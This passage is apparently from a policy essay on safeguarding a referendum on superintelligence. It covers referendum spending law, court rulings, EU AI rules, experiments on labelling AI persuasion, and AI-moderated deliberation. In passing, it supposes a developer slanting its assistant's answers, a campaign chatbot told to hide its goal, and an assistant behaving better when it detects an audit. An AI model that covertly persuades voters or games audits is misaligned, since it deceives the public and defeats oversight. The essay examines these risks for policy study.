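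Even the considered 60% might not be valid consent. Suppose a developer spent two years telling the public that independent scientists had proved superintelligence controllable, when in fact its own staff had secretly written the proof and the proof was wrong. The resulting support would pass every check in the table. Supporters would be real people with steady views, and they would cite the proof in answer to any objection. If the organisers of the deliberative poll believed the proof too, it would appear in the briefing material.

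To find the deception, somebody would have to examine the campaign as well as the voters. They would need to check who wrote the proof, who paid for it and whether it holds up. A pollster could then tell a random half of a new sample what they found and compare support between the two halves.

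## Which referendum rules could protect a vote on AI?

Pollsters can look for manufactured support only after a campaign has produced it. Referendum law can limit the campaign's influence, for example by capping spending, requiring donors to be disclosed or giving voters neutral information. Several countries have such rules, but none of these countries had to plan for a campaigner that also runs the AI assistants voters consult.

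### Spending caps in Britain

The UK's *Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000* limits what campaigners spend but not what donors give them. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, anyone could spend up to £10,000, and most registered campaigners could spend up to £700,000. The Electoral Commission, an independent regulator, also chose a lead campaigner for each side, and each lead campaigner could spend up to £7 million.

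Lead campaigners also got public help, which according to the Electoral Commission included a grant of up to £600,000, referendum broadcasts and one free mailing to voters. City AM's *Brexit* reported that the mailings cost taxpayers £25.4 million, so the free postage was worth far more than the grants.

The caps applied to each campaigner rather than each side. With 60 registered campaigners for Leave and 63 for Remain, the smaller groups on either side could legally have spent more than £40 million together. Remain lost even though it outspent Leave by over £5 million, according to The Herald's *Remain campaign outspent Leave*. When the government proposed the caps in 1999, it accepted that they couldn't make the two sides equal. It mainly wanted to stop rich organisations from getting disproportionate attention.

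Section 125 of the Act, *Restriction on publication etc. of promotional material by central and local government*, bars ministers, councils and most publicly funded bodies from publishing material about the issues in the last 28 days before a vote, although they can answer specific requests and issue press notices. In 2016 the government, which wanted to remain in the EU, spent about £9 million on a leaflet for every household. This was legal because the 28 days had not begun.

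Section 125 does not bind companies. LexBlog's *The EU referendum* (2016) told businesses that they could campaign for either side, within the spending limits.

### How Vote Leave got around its cap

The Court of Appeal's *Good Law Project and The Electoral Commission* (2019) gives the best account of what happened to the £7 million cap. Shortly before the vote, a donor offered money to Vote Leave, the lead campaigner for leaving. Spending it would have taken Vote Leave more than £500,000 over its limit. Vote Leave instead offered funds to Darren Grimes, who ran a smaller group called BeLeave. In the last week of the campaign, Vote Leave paid £620,000 directly to AggregateIQ, an online advertising company that also worked for Vote Leave, for advertisements Grimes had ordered.

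Grimes reported the money, but Vote Leave did not count it as its own spending, and the Electoral Commission at first saw no reason to investigate. In July 2018, two years after the vote, the commission concluded that the groups had worked to a common plan. This finding brought Vote Leave's spending to £7,449,079, according to the BBC's *Brexit*. The commission fined Vote Leave £61,000, according to DW's *Brexit 'Vote Leave' campaign fined and referred to police* (2019). That was less than 1% of what the campaign was allowed to spend. The commission's chief executive had already told MPs that its maximum fines were "just too low", according to PoliticsHome's *Fresh fines for Remain campaigners after referendum expenses breaches*.

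The overspending probably didn't decide the result, though nobody measured its effect. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so the extra £449,079 would have had to switch about 635,000 votes, at 71p each.

The law had a large gap. The Court of Appeal ruled that a gift to an allied campaign isn't the donor's own spending, even if the donor pays the ally's supplier directly. Only the rule on common plans covered these payments, and Parliament had written that rule just for the 2016 vote. The Electoral Commission (2017) asked Parliament to make the 2016 rules permanent. Scotland's 2020 referendum law includes a similar rule in its *Campaign rules*.

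Each side accused the other of splitting up its spending. Britain Stronger in Europe, the lead campaigner for Remain, told MPs that 13 groups seemed to have tried to register as part of a plan to get around Leave's spending caps. The Electoral Commission had rejected them on technical grounds. The pro-Leave MP Priti Patel complained about joint spending by Remain groups, but the commission found "nothing beyond conjecture" to support her, according to PoliticsHome's *Electoral Commission dismisses Brexiteer Priti Patel's complaints over official Remain campaign*. An AI developer could split its spending among friendly nonprofits and customer groups in the same way, and AI would make it cheaper to run dozens of them.

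### Neutral governments and visible donors

Ireland restricts its government more tightly. In 1995 the government planned to spend £500,000 on publicity for a Yes vote in a referendum to allow divorce. A week before the vote, the Supreme Court found this unconstitutional in *McKenna v. An Taoiseach (No. 2)* (1995). The Irish Times' *A tale of two Supreme Court rulings against government referendum publicity campaigns* explains that one-sided public spending put the voting rights of Yes supporters above those of their opponents. Ministers may still campaign, but any information they publish with public money must be neutral.

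Ireland set up an independent Referendum Commission in 1998 to inform voters. It had to present the arguments for and against each proposal until a 2001 law removed that duty and left it to explain what the proposal would do. A permanent Electoral Commission took over the work in 2023.

The *McKenna* ruling didn't change the result of the divorce vote, which Yes narrowly won. Des Hanafin, who had campaigned against divorce, asked the courts to overturn the result. The Irish Times' *Evidence of effect on voters "speculative"* reports that one judge agreed the government's spending was wrongful but saw no proof that it had measurably influenced voters. Under that standard, a developer that broke the rules could keep its majority, because a secret ballot makes it almost impossible to prove how people would otherwise have voted.

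The Council of Europe's Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, recommends a lower bar for annulling a vote. Its non-binding *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) says courts should be able to annul a vote if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". The Commission also suggests that a court might annul a vote if a campaign far exceeds its spending cap. It calls for campaigns to reveal their funding before the vote and advises countries to exclude corporate donations.

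Switzerland relies on disclosure and does not limit how much a donor can give. Under its *Federal Act on Political Rights*, anyone who spends more than 50,000 francs on a national vote must reveal how they funded the campaign, including gifts of more than 15,000 francs. The Swiss Federal Audit Office publishes campaign budgets at least 30 days before the vote and final figures 75 days after it, according to its *Transparency in political funding* (2026).

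Voters can therefore miss money that arrives late. Swiss campaigners announced 8.75 million francs before the votes of 8 March 2026, but Swissinfo's *Swiss March 8 vote campaigns cost CHF11 million* (2026) puts the final total at 11 million. In September 2024, supporters of a biodiversity initiative spent 800,000 francs more than they had announced, according to The Swiss Times' *Parties spend more on September vote than announced* (2024). ch.ch's *Financing of political parties* lists a maximum fine of 40,000 francs for breaking the rules, which a large company could treat as a minor expense.

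### What voters learn from a citizens' statement

Oregon has tried to inform voters better through its Citizens' Initiative Review, in which 20 to 24 randomly selected voters spend several days questioning experts and advocates from both sides of a ballot measure. They then write a one-page statement with the key facts and the best arguments for and against. The state includes the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter.

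*Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 of these reviews in five states, with 10,872 voters. The voters judged whether claims about the measure were true or false, some after reading the statement and others without reading it. Those who had read it were right about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for those who hadn't, though the paper also describes the gain as about 10 points. Democrats and Republicans improved by similar amounts.

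The statement also did somewhat better than the official voter guide. People who read only the statement were right 50% of the time, and people who read only the guide 44%. But the effects were usually small. Of 69 claims with enough answers to analyse, voters became clearly more accurate on 33 and less accurate on three, although those declines could have been due to chance.

More than 40% of Oregon voters seek out the statement. If they all gained 10 to 16 points in accuracy, the accuracy of the whole electorate would rise by about 4 to 6 points. A panel on superintelligence would have a harder job than most, because nobody yet knows whether people could control superintelligence. The panel could check who funded a study or what existing systems can do, but on the question of control it would have to describe the experts' disagreement.

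### What American courts would allow

Many of the leading AI developers are American, and the US Supreme Court has ruled out most limits on ballot spending. In *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), it struck down a Massachusetts law that stopped companies from spending on ballot measures unless the measure materially affected their business. Massachusetts feared that companies would drown out everyone else. By five votes to four, the court held that the value of speech to the public doesn't depend on whether a company is speaking, and that voters can judge the arguments and their source for themselves. It also reasoned that spending on a ballot measure doesn't carry the risk of corruption that donations to a candidate do, because there is no candidate to return the favour.

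Even the Massachusetts law would have let AI developers campaign on superintelligence, since a ban would clearly affect their business.

In *Citizens Against Rent Control v. Berkeley* (1981), the US Supreme Court struck down a city's $250 limit on donations to groups campaigning on ballot measures. It held that the limit restricted people's freedom to pool their money and speak together, and that publishing donors' names would protect voters well enough. *Citizens United* (2010) was about candidate elections, but its reasoning also applies beyond them. The court let companies spend unlimited amounts on independent political advertising and rejected the argument that government may restrict spending to stop wealth from distorting debate.

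Disclosure rules remain lawful, and the Supreme Court upheld them by eight votes to one in *Citizens United*. It has made exceptions, as in 1995, when it protected an Ohio woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. Governments can also fund neutral information and give both sides the same grant. But in 2011 the court struck down an Arizona scheme that gave candidates extra public money when their opponents spent more, so a similar scheme for the poorer side of a referendum would probably fail.

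In *Bellotti*, the court said it would still consider evidence that corporate advocacy was about to undermine the democratic process. A state could cite the experiments on AI persuasion as such evidence, but most of the measured effects fade, and *Citizens United* has made the court less likely to accept the argument.

The US also has no national referendum. Many states hold votes on laws, but a vote in California could not authorise superintelligence for the whole country. A binding national vote would require a constitutional amendment, which could in principle also permit spending caps.

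### A possible set of rules

A country that put superintelligence to a vote could combine several of these rules. The final column below shows the likely position in the United States without such an amendment.

| Rule | Tactic it blocks | How a campaign could evade it | US law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal total spending cap for each side | Outspending opponents | Advertise before the cap applies, or praise AI without mentioning the vote | Unlawful |
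| Public money for the poorer side | Drowning out opponents who can't afford to reply | Set up a weak opposing group to claim the grant | Lawful as equal grants |
| Ban on campaigning through a company's own products | Sending notices to users of an AI assistant | Slant the assistant's ordinary answers | Probably unlawful |
| Neutral commission that writes the question and informs voters | Loaded wording and one-sided information | Influence who appoints its members or which experts they consult | Lawful |
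| Names of donors published before the vote | Hiding behind front groups | Pass money through nonprofits, or donate in the last few days | Lawful |
| Second vote after about a year | Winning with a late surge or a lie that nobody has exposed yet | Repeat the surge before the second vote | Lawful if state law provides for it |

The total cap would fix a weakness in the British system, which lets a side spend more by adding groups. Suppose each side could spend £30 million, with £20 million for the lead campaigner and £10 million for everyone else to share. A developer with 100 friendly groups could then spend no more than a developer with one, whereas in Britain the 100 groups could have spent up to £70 million. The commission would have to allocate shares in advance, or an opponent could pose as a supporter and use up a side's allowance.

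The cap would also need to start early. Britain's 2016 limits covered only ten weeks, while Uber and Lyft began putting money into Proposition 22 more than a year before the vote. *Spending limits explainer* (2026), by the British campaign group Spotlight on Corruption, proposes that limits on election spending should apply all year. In a vote on superintelligence, it would be hard to decide which of a developer's many advertisements for AI count as campaigning.

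A spending cap can't replace the ban on campaigning through a company's own products, because in-app campaigning of the kind Uber used costs so little. At an assumed advertising rate of £10 per thousand views, a notice shown to 30 million people would cost £300,000, or 1% of the £30 million cap. The commission should also count free help as part of a campaign's spending. It did so in 2016 for services provided free or at a non-commercial discount of more than 10%, according to Civil Society's *Electoral Commission publishes EU referendum guidance*. Under the same rule, a developer that lent its best AI system to a friendly campaign would use up some of that campaign's allowance.

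Public money works best as an equal, fixed grant to both sides, large enough for each to reach every voter. The grant helps the poorer side more, because it makes up a larger share of that side's budget. Topping up the poorer side until both have equal funds would give it less reason to raise money, and the richer side more reason to hide its own.

The second vote would help because persuasion fades quickly. If a late campaign raised support from 48% to 55%, and its effect faded as AI's did in the experiments with debaters and canvassers, to 14% of its original size after ten months, support would fall back to about 49%. Building superintelligence would have to be banned between the votes, or the second might come too late. Supporters would have to win both votes and opponents only one, which is hard to defend unless the decision is irreversible. To limit the opponents' advantage, the law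 could let supporters try again after a defeat, once they had waited as long as the interval between the two votes.

Legislators would need to settle all this well before anyone called a vote. The Venice Commission's code says the basic rules should not apply to a referendum held within a year of their adoption, and should not be written for one particular vote. It also allows a special majority for matters of fundamental constitutional importance. A threshold of 60%, which Proposition 22 would not have met, could give "strong" public buy-in a definite meaning.

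### Would caps silence people or protect media owners?

Caps and product bans restrict speech, including true speech that voters would want to hear. The rules also affect people without company backing. In Britain, for example, someone who knowingly spends more than £10,000 on a referendum campaign without registering commits a crime.

But a campaign with £30 million and a free mailing can present all its evidence to every voter, and more money would mostly let it repeat itself. Justice Byron White, who dissented in *Bellotti*, argued that the law gives companies special advantages to help them make money, and that a state may stop them from using the resulting wealth to dominate politics. His argument doesn't cover rich individuals such as Marc Andreessen, so a cap that includes them has to rest on voters' interest in hearing both sides. I think that interest justifies a generous cap, but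 not one so low that campaigns have to leave out arguments.

Spending caps may also strengthen whoever already controls the media. British law doesn't count newspaper articles or broadcast programmes as referendum spending. Under similar rules, OpenAI could have its talk show TBPN argue for superintelligence every day without using any of its allowance, while a small group of opponents used up theirs buying airtime to reply.

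The law could count a programme as campaign spending if its owner has a direct stake in the vote. That would stop OpenAI from using TBPN this way, but officials would have to decide which episodes were campaigning rather than journalism. A government that wanted a particular result could abuse that power. Guaranteeing airtime to both sides would be safer. The Venice Commission's code calls for equal access to public broadcasters' referendum programmes and minimum access to private ones. Newspaper owners would still have more influence than other people, as they do in ordinary elections, but their readers could at least hear the other side elsewhere.

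## Can law limit AI-generated persuasion during a vote on AI?

A spending cap does little to restrain a chatbot that can talk to a million voters for almost nothing. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have written rules for AI-generated political content, mostly to address faked videos and hidden bots. But the AI systems with the largest measured effects argue with people in text and cite many facts. A developer could run one that tells the truth and discloses that it is AI.

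The table shows how far the main kinds of law would reach such a chatbot. Deepfakes are realistic fake images, audio or video.

| What the law regulates | Main examples | Would it reach a truthful chatbot that argues for superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|
| False depictions | US state laws against political deepfakes | No |
| Undisclosed bots | California's bot law and the EU's duty to tell people they are talking to AI | It would only have to identify itself as AI |
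| Automated calls | US rules on AI voices | Only if it phones people |
| Paid political advertising | The EU's advertising regulation | Probably only the advertisements that lead people to it |
| Manipulative techniques | The EU's ban on harmful manipulation | Probably not |
| Systems built to influence votes | The EU's list of high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027, but not if it is a general-purpose assistant |

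### What European law covers

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI, requires openness about others, and puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that gave accurate reasons under its sponsor's name would probably not break this ban.

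A chatbot that hid its purpose might, but a regulator would also have to show that significant harm was likely. If the harm is superintelligence itself, the regulator would have to take a side in the dispute the vote was meant to settle.

Article 50 requires developers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed several parts of the Act but not this one, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, explains. The regulation gave developers of systems already on the market before August until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

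The most relevant part of the Act is Annex III, its list of high-risk systems, which includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep automatic records and allow for human oversight. The Omnibus moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, and a system already on the market by then will be exempt until its design changes significantly. A campaign could therefore avoid the rules in a 2028 referendum by launching its chatbot in November 2027.

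The word "intended" leaves a larger gap. A developer will describe its assistant as a general-purpose tool, so the assistant won't count as a system built to influence votes, even if its answers influence more voters than any campaign's chatbot. A regulator would need evidence that the developer meant the assistant to influence the vote, such as hidden instructions about the referendum.

The EU also has a law on political advertising, *Regulation (EU) 2024/900*, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, political advertisements must carry a clear label and show who paid for them and how much they cost. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr write in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) that the law does not govern AI chatbots. It would presumably still cover a paid advertisement that invited voters to talk to one.

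According to the encyclopedia article *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, Google and Meta decided to stop carrying political advertisements in the EU rather than comply with the EU's rules on them. This could help developers in a vote on superintelligence, because their opponents would lose two of the biggest places to advertise online, while a developer could still reach its users through its own assistant.

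### Why an assistant's answers are hard to treat as advertising

An advertisement normally has a sponsor, a price and a fixed text. When a voter asks an assistant about superintelligence, nobody has paid to place the answer, the voter started the conversation, and the wording will be different the next time someone asks.

If someone asks whether superintelligence could cure cancer, an assistant may reasonably answer that it might, without mentioning that people could lose control of it. But if the assistant also leaves out that risk in 9,000 of 10,000 answers about whether to build superintelligence, it has much the same effect as a campaign, though no single answer proves this. The pattern doesn't prove intent either, because models can pick up a bias towards AI from their training text.

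A legislature could instead require balanced answers. Officials would have to decide what counts as balanced, and an American developer would argue that its assistant's answers are protected speech, like a newspaper's editorials. Courts have not settled whether they are. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a Character.AI chatbot, declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. If higher courts agreed, states would have much more room to regulate assistants.

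### What American courts have struck down

The United States has several narrow rules. California's bot law, SB 1001, has applied since 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote, so a bot that discloses that it is a bot complies.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under an older law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent. A few weeks earlier, robocalls that imitated President Biden had told New Hampshire voters not to vote.

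The Federal Election Commission decided in September 2024 not to write new rules on AI in campaign advertisements. It said the existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting candidates applies whatever technology people use. The commission oversees elections for federal office, so it would be little help in a state referendum on superintelligence.

California went further in 2024 with AB 2839, a law against deceptive election deepfakes. Several satirists challenged it, including a man who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). Judge John Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the toughest constitutional test. A state that restricts speech because of its content must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive method would work.

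Mendez agreed that protecting elections was a compelling reason, but found the law far too broad. It punished only fakes that might harm a candidate, not ones that might help. It also let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue over it, whether or not it had hurt them. He suggested narrower options, such as banning false statements about when and where to vote, or allowing only candidates who were actually harmed to sue.

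The law would have done little to protect a vote on superintelligence anyway. It covered fake depictions of candidates, officials and voting equipment, so it would have allowed a fake video of a famous scientist declaring superintelligence safe. Hawaii's law was broader because it also covered topics that might appear on the ballot. A federal judge there held it unconstitutional too, and treated that coverage as one sign that the law regulated speech by subject, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hawaii Deepfake Election Law is Unconstitutional, Court Says*.

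Mendez also ruled against AB 2655, which required online platforms to remove election deepfakes. The Washington Times (2025) reports that he found that it conflicts with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Section 230 may not cover an AI assistant, since the developer's own system writes the answers.

All of these rulings came from trial courts, and other judges could disagree. But the rulings suggest that a ban on AI persuasion would fail in court, particularly if it covered true statements.

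Disclosure rules, like those the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*, usually have a better chance because they add information without removing the message. But the disclaimers in California's and Hawaii's laws didn't save them. California's law required satirists to state on screen that they had manipulated the content, in text so large that it could fill the whole picture. Mendez wrote that this "would kill the joke". He also refused to apply the more lenient test that courts use for campaign funding, and held that a law forcing people to add statements to non-commercial speech must pass strict scrutiny.

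A state could probably require a campaign chatbot to name its sponsor, much as it does for other political messages. The law would be harder to defend the more it required the chatbot to say.

### Telling people it's AI makes little difference

Even a lawful label is useful only if it changes how readers respond to the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing.

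The messages raised support by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no detectable difference to how much their views changed.

Earlier research was less clear. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. But people may rate an argument poorly and still change their minds because of it, and the change of mind is what matters in a vote.

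Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested labels in live conversations in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot worked the same way for everyone, and only the information on the participant's screen varied.

| What participants saw | Average change in support |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
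| The same label, plus the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. Among people not shown it, at least 98% realised this, and almost 30% falsely remembered seeing a label. The longer notice revealed which policy the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade people, and that the campaign had told it to hide this goal. Those who saw the notice argued back more and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign.

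The researchers chose policies on which AI had already proved persuasive, and tested only one model. They also can't tell which part of the notice made the AI less persuasive. If it was the instruction to hide the goal, a campaign could delete that instruction and lose much less of its influence.

A general warning may also weaken AI persuasion. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before talking with a chatbot about housing or another political topic, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%. Telling participants which side the chatbot would take did not detectably reduce the change further.

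The study has not yet been peer-reviewed, and the reduction was modest in absolute terms, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Still, both teams found that people resist more when they learn that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. Learning only that it is AI doesn't have that effect.

In the e-book experiment, a "Sponsored" label and a warning barely changed what readers chose, which is a reason for caution. The readers may have cared less about a free book than about politics, though. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day.

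If the British result held in a real campaign, a chatbot that reached half the public just before the vote would move average opinion by about 3 points instead of 6. That could decide a close vote. But neither team tested whether its warnings reduced the effect of false claims more than true ones. If a warning halves both, voters become harder to influence but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

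The notice that worked in Britain would be difficult to require in the United States, because a campaign would have to publish a long statement that damages its own case. The general warning would be easier, because a government can issue it in its own name, for example in the official voter guide, without forcing anyone else to say anything. Mendez listed publicly funded education about AI among the alternatives California could have tried.

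### Developers' own rules

Developers can restrict political uses of their systems without a new law. In January 2024 OpenAI suspended the developer of a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, because OpenAI's rules did not allow political campaigning. A private company can act within days, and its restrictions don't have to pass strict scrutiny.

But these rules vary between companies, and their effect depends on how well each company enforces them. Colin Allred's campaign chatbot ran on Claude, and in the first experiment by Chen and his co-authors, four leading models all complied when asked to argue for political positions. Someone who runs a freely available model on their own computers can ignore the developer's policy.

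In a vote on superintelligence, the company writing the policy would also be seeking the public's permission. It could ban campaign chatbots, which would stop its opponents from using its best model, while leaving its own assistant's answers unchanged. The ban would look neutral but favour the developer. I would trust such a policy only if outsiders could check the assistant as well.

### Auditing assistants before a vote

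Researchers can already do some of that checking from outside. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, audited four search engines and two language models before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They used software to simulate users in five EU countries and 15 US counties and collected answers to about 4,360 election queries.

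In Europe, search results mentioned far-right parties and politicians more than polls, past elections or media attention would predict. In the US, Google's results favoured topics that mattered more to Republican voters, while other search engines favoured those that mattered more to Democratic voters. The audit didn't measure whether any of this changed votes. A first referendum on superintelligence would have no past results to serve as a baseline, so auditors would have to justify some other standard.

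A slanted answer can come from the assistant or from the web pages it reads. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) helps separate the two by supplying a fixed set of ten search results for each of five questions about the midterms, drawn as far as possible from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers. One set contains an article that wrongly attributes views about the 9/11 attacks to a Senate candidate, so an auditor could see whether an assistant repeats the error. For three questions, there weren't enough right-leaning articles to balance the set.

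Auditors could do the same for superintelligence by giving every assistant the same ten articles, five from each side. They would also need a test with live search results, because an assistant could pass the first test and still give one-sided answers if one side had filled the web with pages designed for AI systems to pick up. Designing pages this way is called generative engine optimisation, and *VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) studies how it affects electoral visibility.

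Outside auditors can't see an assistant's hidden instructions, but a regulator might be able to. The Omnibus lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order the companies it supervises to keep relevant data and give it access to their AI systems. A company that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. However, the office can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, which doesn't require politically balanced answers.

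Legislators could also require developers to accept audits, without regulating what their assistants say. Auditors might publish, for example, that one assistant mentions the risk of losing control in 20% of its answers about superintelligence and another in 70%, and voters could draw their own conclusions. Auditors would have to use ordinary accounts, give no warning and continue until voting day, because a developer can change its assistant in minutes or make it behave better when it detects a test.

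### Keeping records of campaign chatbots

Journalists can watch a television advertisement and check its claims, but a campaign chatbot has a different private conversation with each voter. It could promise cures to one person and warn another about China without anybody noticing the difference.

A referendum law could require registered campaigns to save these conversations, along with the chatbot's instructions and the name of the model, and give the electoral commission access to them. The commission could read a random sample instead of every conversation. If a chatbot made the same false claim in one conversation in 100, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including it.

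The records would also show whether a campaign had been honest about its chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on what the operator chooses to report, and they want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

Logging puts voters' privacy at risk, because they may tell a chatbot about their illnesses or their politics. The campaign should remove names before it hands over the logs, and the commission should delete them once the deadline for challenging the result has passed. Some people will still say less if they know that an official might read the conversation.

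I don't think the law should extend this duty to ordinary assistants. The commission would then hold millions of people's private conversations, most of which have nothing to do with the vote. Auditors can learn how an assistant answers by asking it questions themselves.

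## Can AI-run deliberation help people form their own view?

AI can also help voters compare arguments and work out what they think, without arguing for one side. Deliberative polls already do this, but they are expensive, partly because they need trained moderators. If AI could do the moderators' work, a country could offer similar deliberations to far more people before a vote on superintelligence. Trials suggest that AI can do much of this work but can also change what groups decide, even when nobody has told it to.

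### Polis and the map of opinions

Polis is free software that shows where a large group of people agree and disagree. The organiser writes opening statements, such as "Governments should license the most powerful AI systems". Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to each other, but they can add short statements for others to vote on.

The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It reduces this table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike are close together, then sorts them into two to five groups. It also looks for statements that are popular in every group, which *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls "group informed consensus".

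Suppose one group has 80 people and another has 20. If 95% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one accept a statement, it has 78% support overall. A statement that 75% of each group accepts has slightly less support, but it is better common ground because most people in both groups accept it.

Polis is best known for its use in Taiwan, where the civic project vTaiwan ran a consultation on how to regulate Uber. The results were not binding, but the government drew on them when it changed its taxi rules. Its dispute with Uber continued for years. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) reports that Polis sorted participants into five groups in a later vTaiwan exercise on AI regulation. Five is the most Polis can report, so a different method might have found more.

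The map also depends on choices that participants never see. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations. Polis normally builds each new grouping on the previous one. When he grouped the final votes from scratch, the number of groups changed in 42 of the 112 conversations he could test.

From 2018 Polis also favoured statements that people tended to agree with when it chose what to show participants. Other things being equal, a statement that 30 out of 30 voters had accepted got 961 times the priority of one that all 30 had rejected. A bug disabled this weighting from March 2025 until July 2026. When the weighting is on, participants may seem to agree more than they do, because they see fewer of the statements they would reject.

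### How the Habermas Machine writes a shared statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine tries to write a statement that everyone in a small group can endorse. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works in six steps:

1. Each participant, usually one of five, privately writes a short opinion.
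2. A language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats this process to produce several winning drafts.
5. Participants rank those drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's favourite.
6. Participants privately criticise the favourite. The machine writes revised statements, and the group ranks those too.

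In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. In one experiment, 75 groups compared its statements with a human mediator's and preferred the AI's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professionals might have done better.

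The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on either side of an issue. This gap grew by about 8 points on average, as when a 60–40 split becomes 64–36. It didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions, so the mediation seems to have caused the increase.

People can agree without understanding the issue, though. The researchers also ran an online assembly with 200 people demographically representative of the UK. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but participants had heard no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine doesn't inform people. It also doesn't check facts, so if a group wrongly believed that scientists had proved superintelligence controllable, the machine could help its members agree on a statement that said so.

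Some critics object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to deliberate for themselves. Defenders reply that common ground can include an agreed description of a disagreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) argues that such a description can clarify what people need to vote on. Before a referendum, that would be a better use of AI than seeking consensus, because voters can make a decision about superintelligence without all agreeing on it.

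### AI moderators in small groups

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform runs spoken discussions, ideally for 8 to 15 people, without a human moderator. It manages a queue of speakers, limits how long each can talk, and privately prompts quiet participants, sometimes suggesting an argument the group has barely discussed. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes the platform's design and reports that more than 30,000 people used it between 2018 and 2025.

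They also describe a randomised trial in Finland by Grönlund and colleagues, in which participants met in person with a human moderator, met by video with a human moderator, or used the platform. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups, so software that mainly manages turns can probably replace a moderator without changing the result much.

Systems that join the conversation have a more mixed record. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), 1,475 people chose a city for a sporting event in groups whose members each held different information. An AI facilitator got them to share more of it, but neither AI nor human facilitators improved their final decisions. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports an experiment in which a bot broadened the discussion by introducing arguments the group had missed, even when people knew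 it was AI.

A chatbot can also prepare people for a group discussion. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

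The chatbot groups scored 0.31 standard deviations higher for discussion quality than the video groups, so a typical chatbot group would do better than about 62% of video groups. The AI model that ran the chatbot also scored the discussions, although the researchers checked its scores against another model and a sample of human ratings.

When people's opinions shifted may matter more. In the chatbot condition, they shifted after the private conversation, before the group had met, while in the other two conditions they shifted after the group discussion. The researchers had told the chatbot to be neutral, but a biased one could have influenced people before they heard from anyone who disagreed.

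### Where a tool can steer the result

An organiser who chooses the question can influence a deliberation before it begins. "How should people share the benefits of superintelligence?" assumes that somebody will build it. Even if the question is fair, the organiser might give medical cures two pages in the briefing and loss of control one paragraph.

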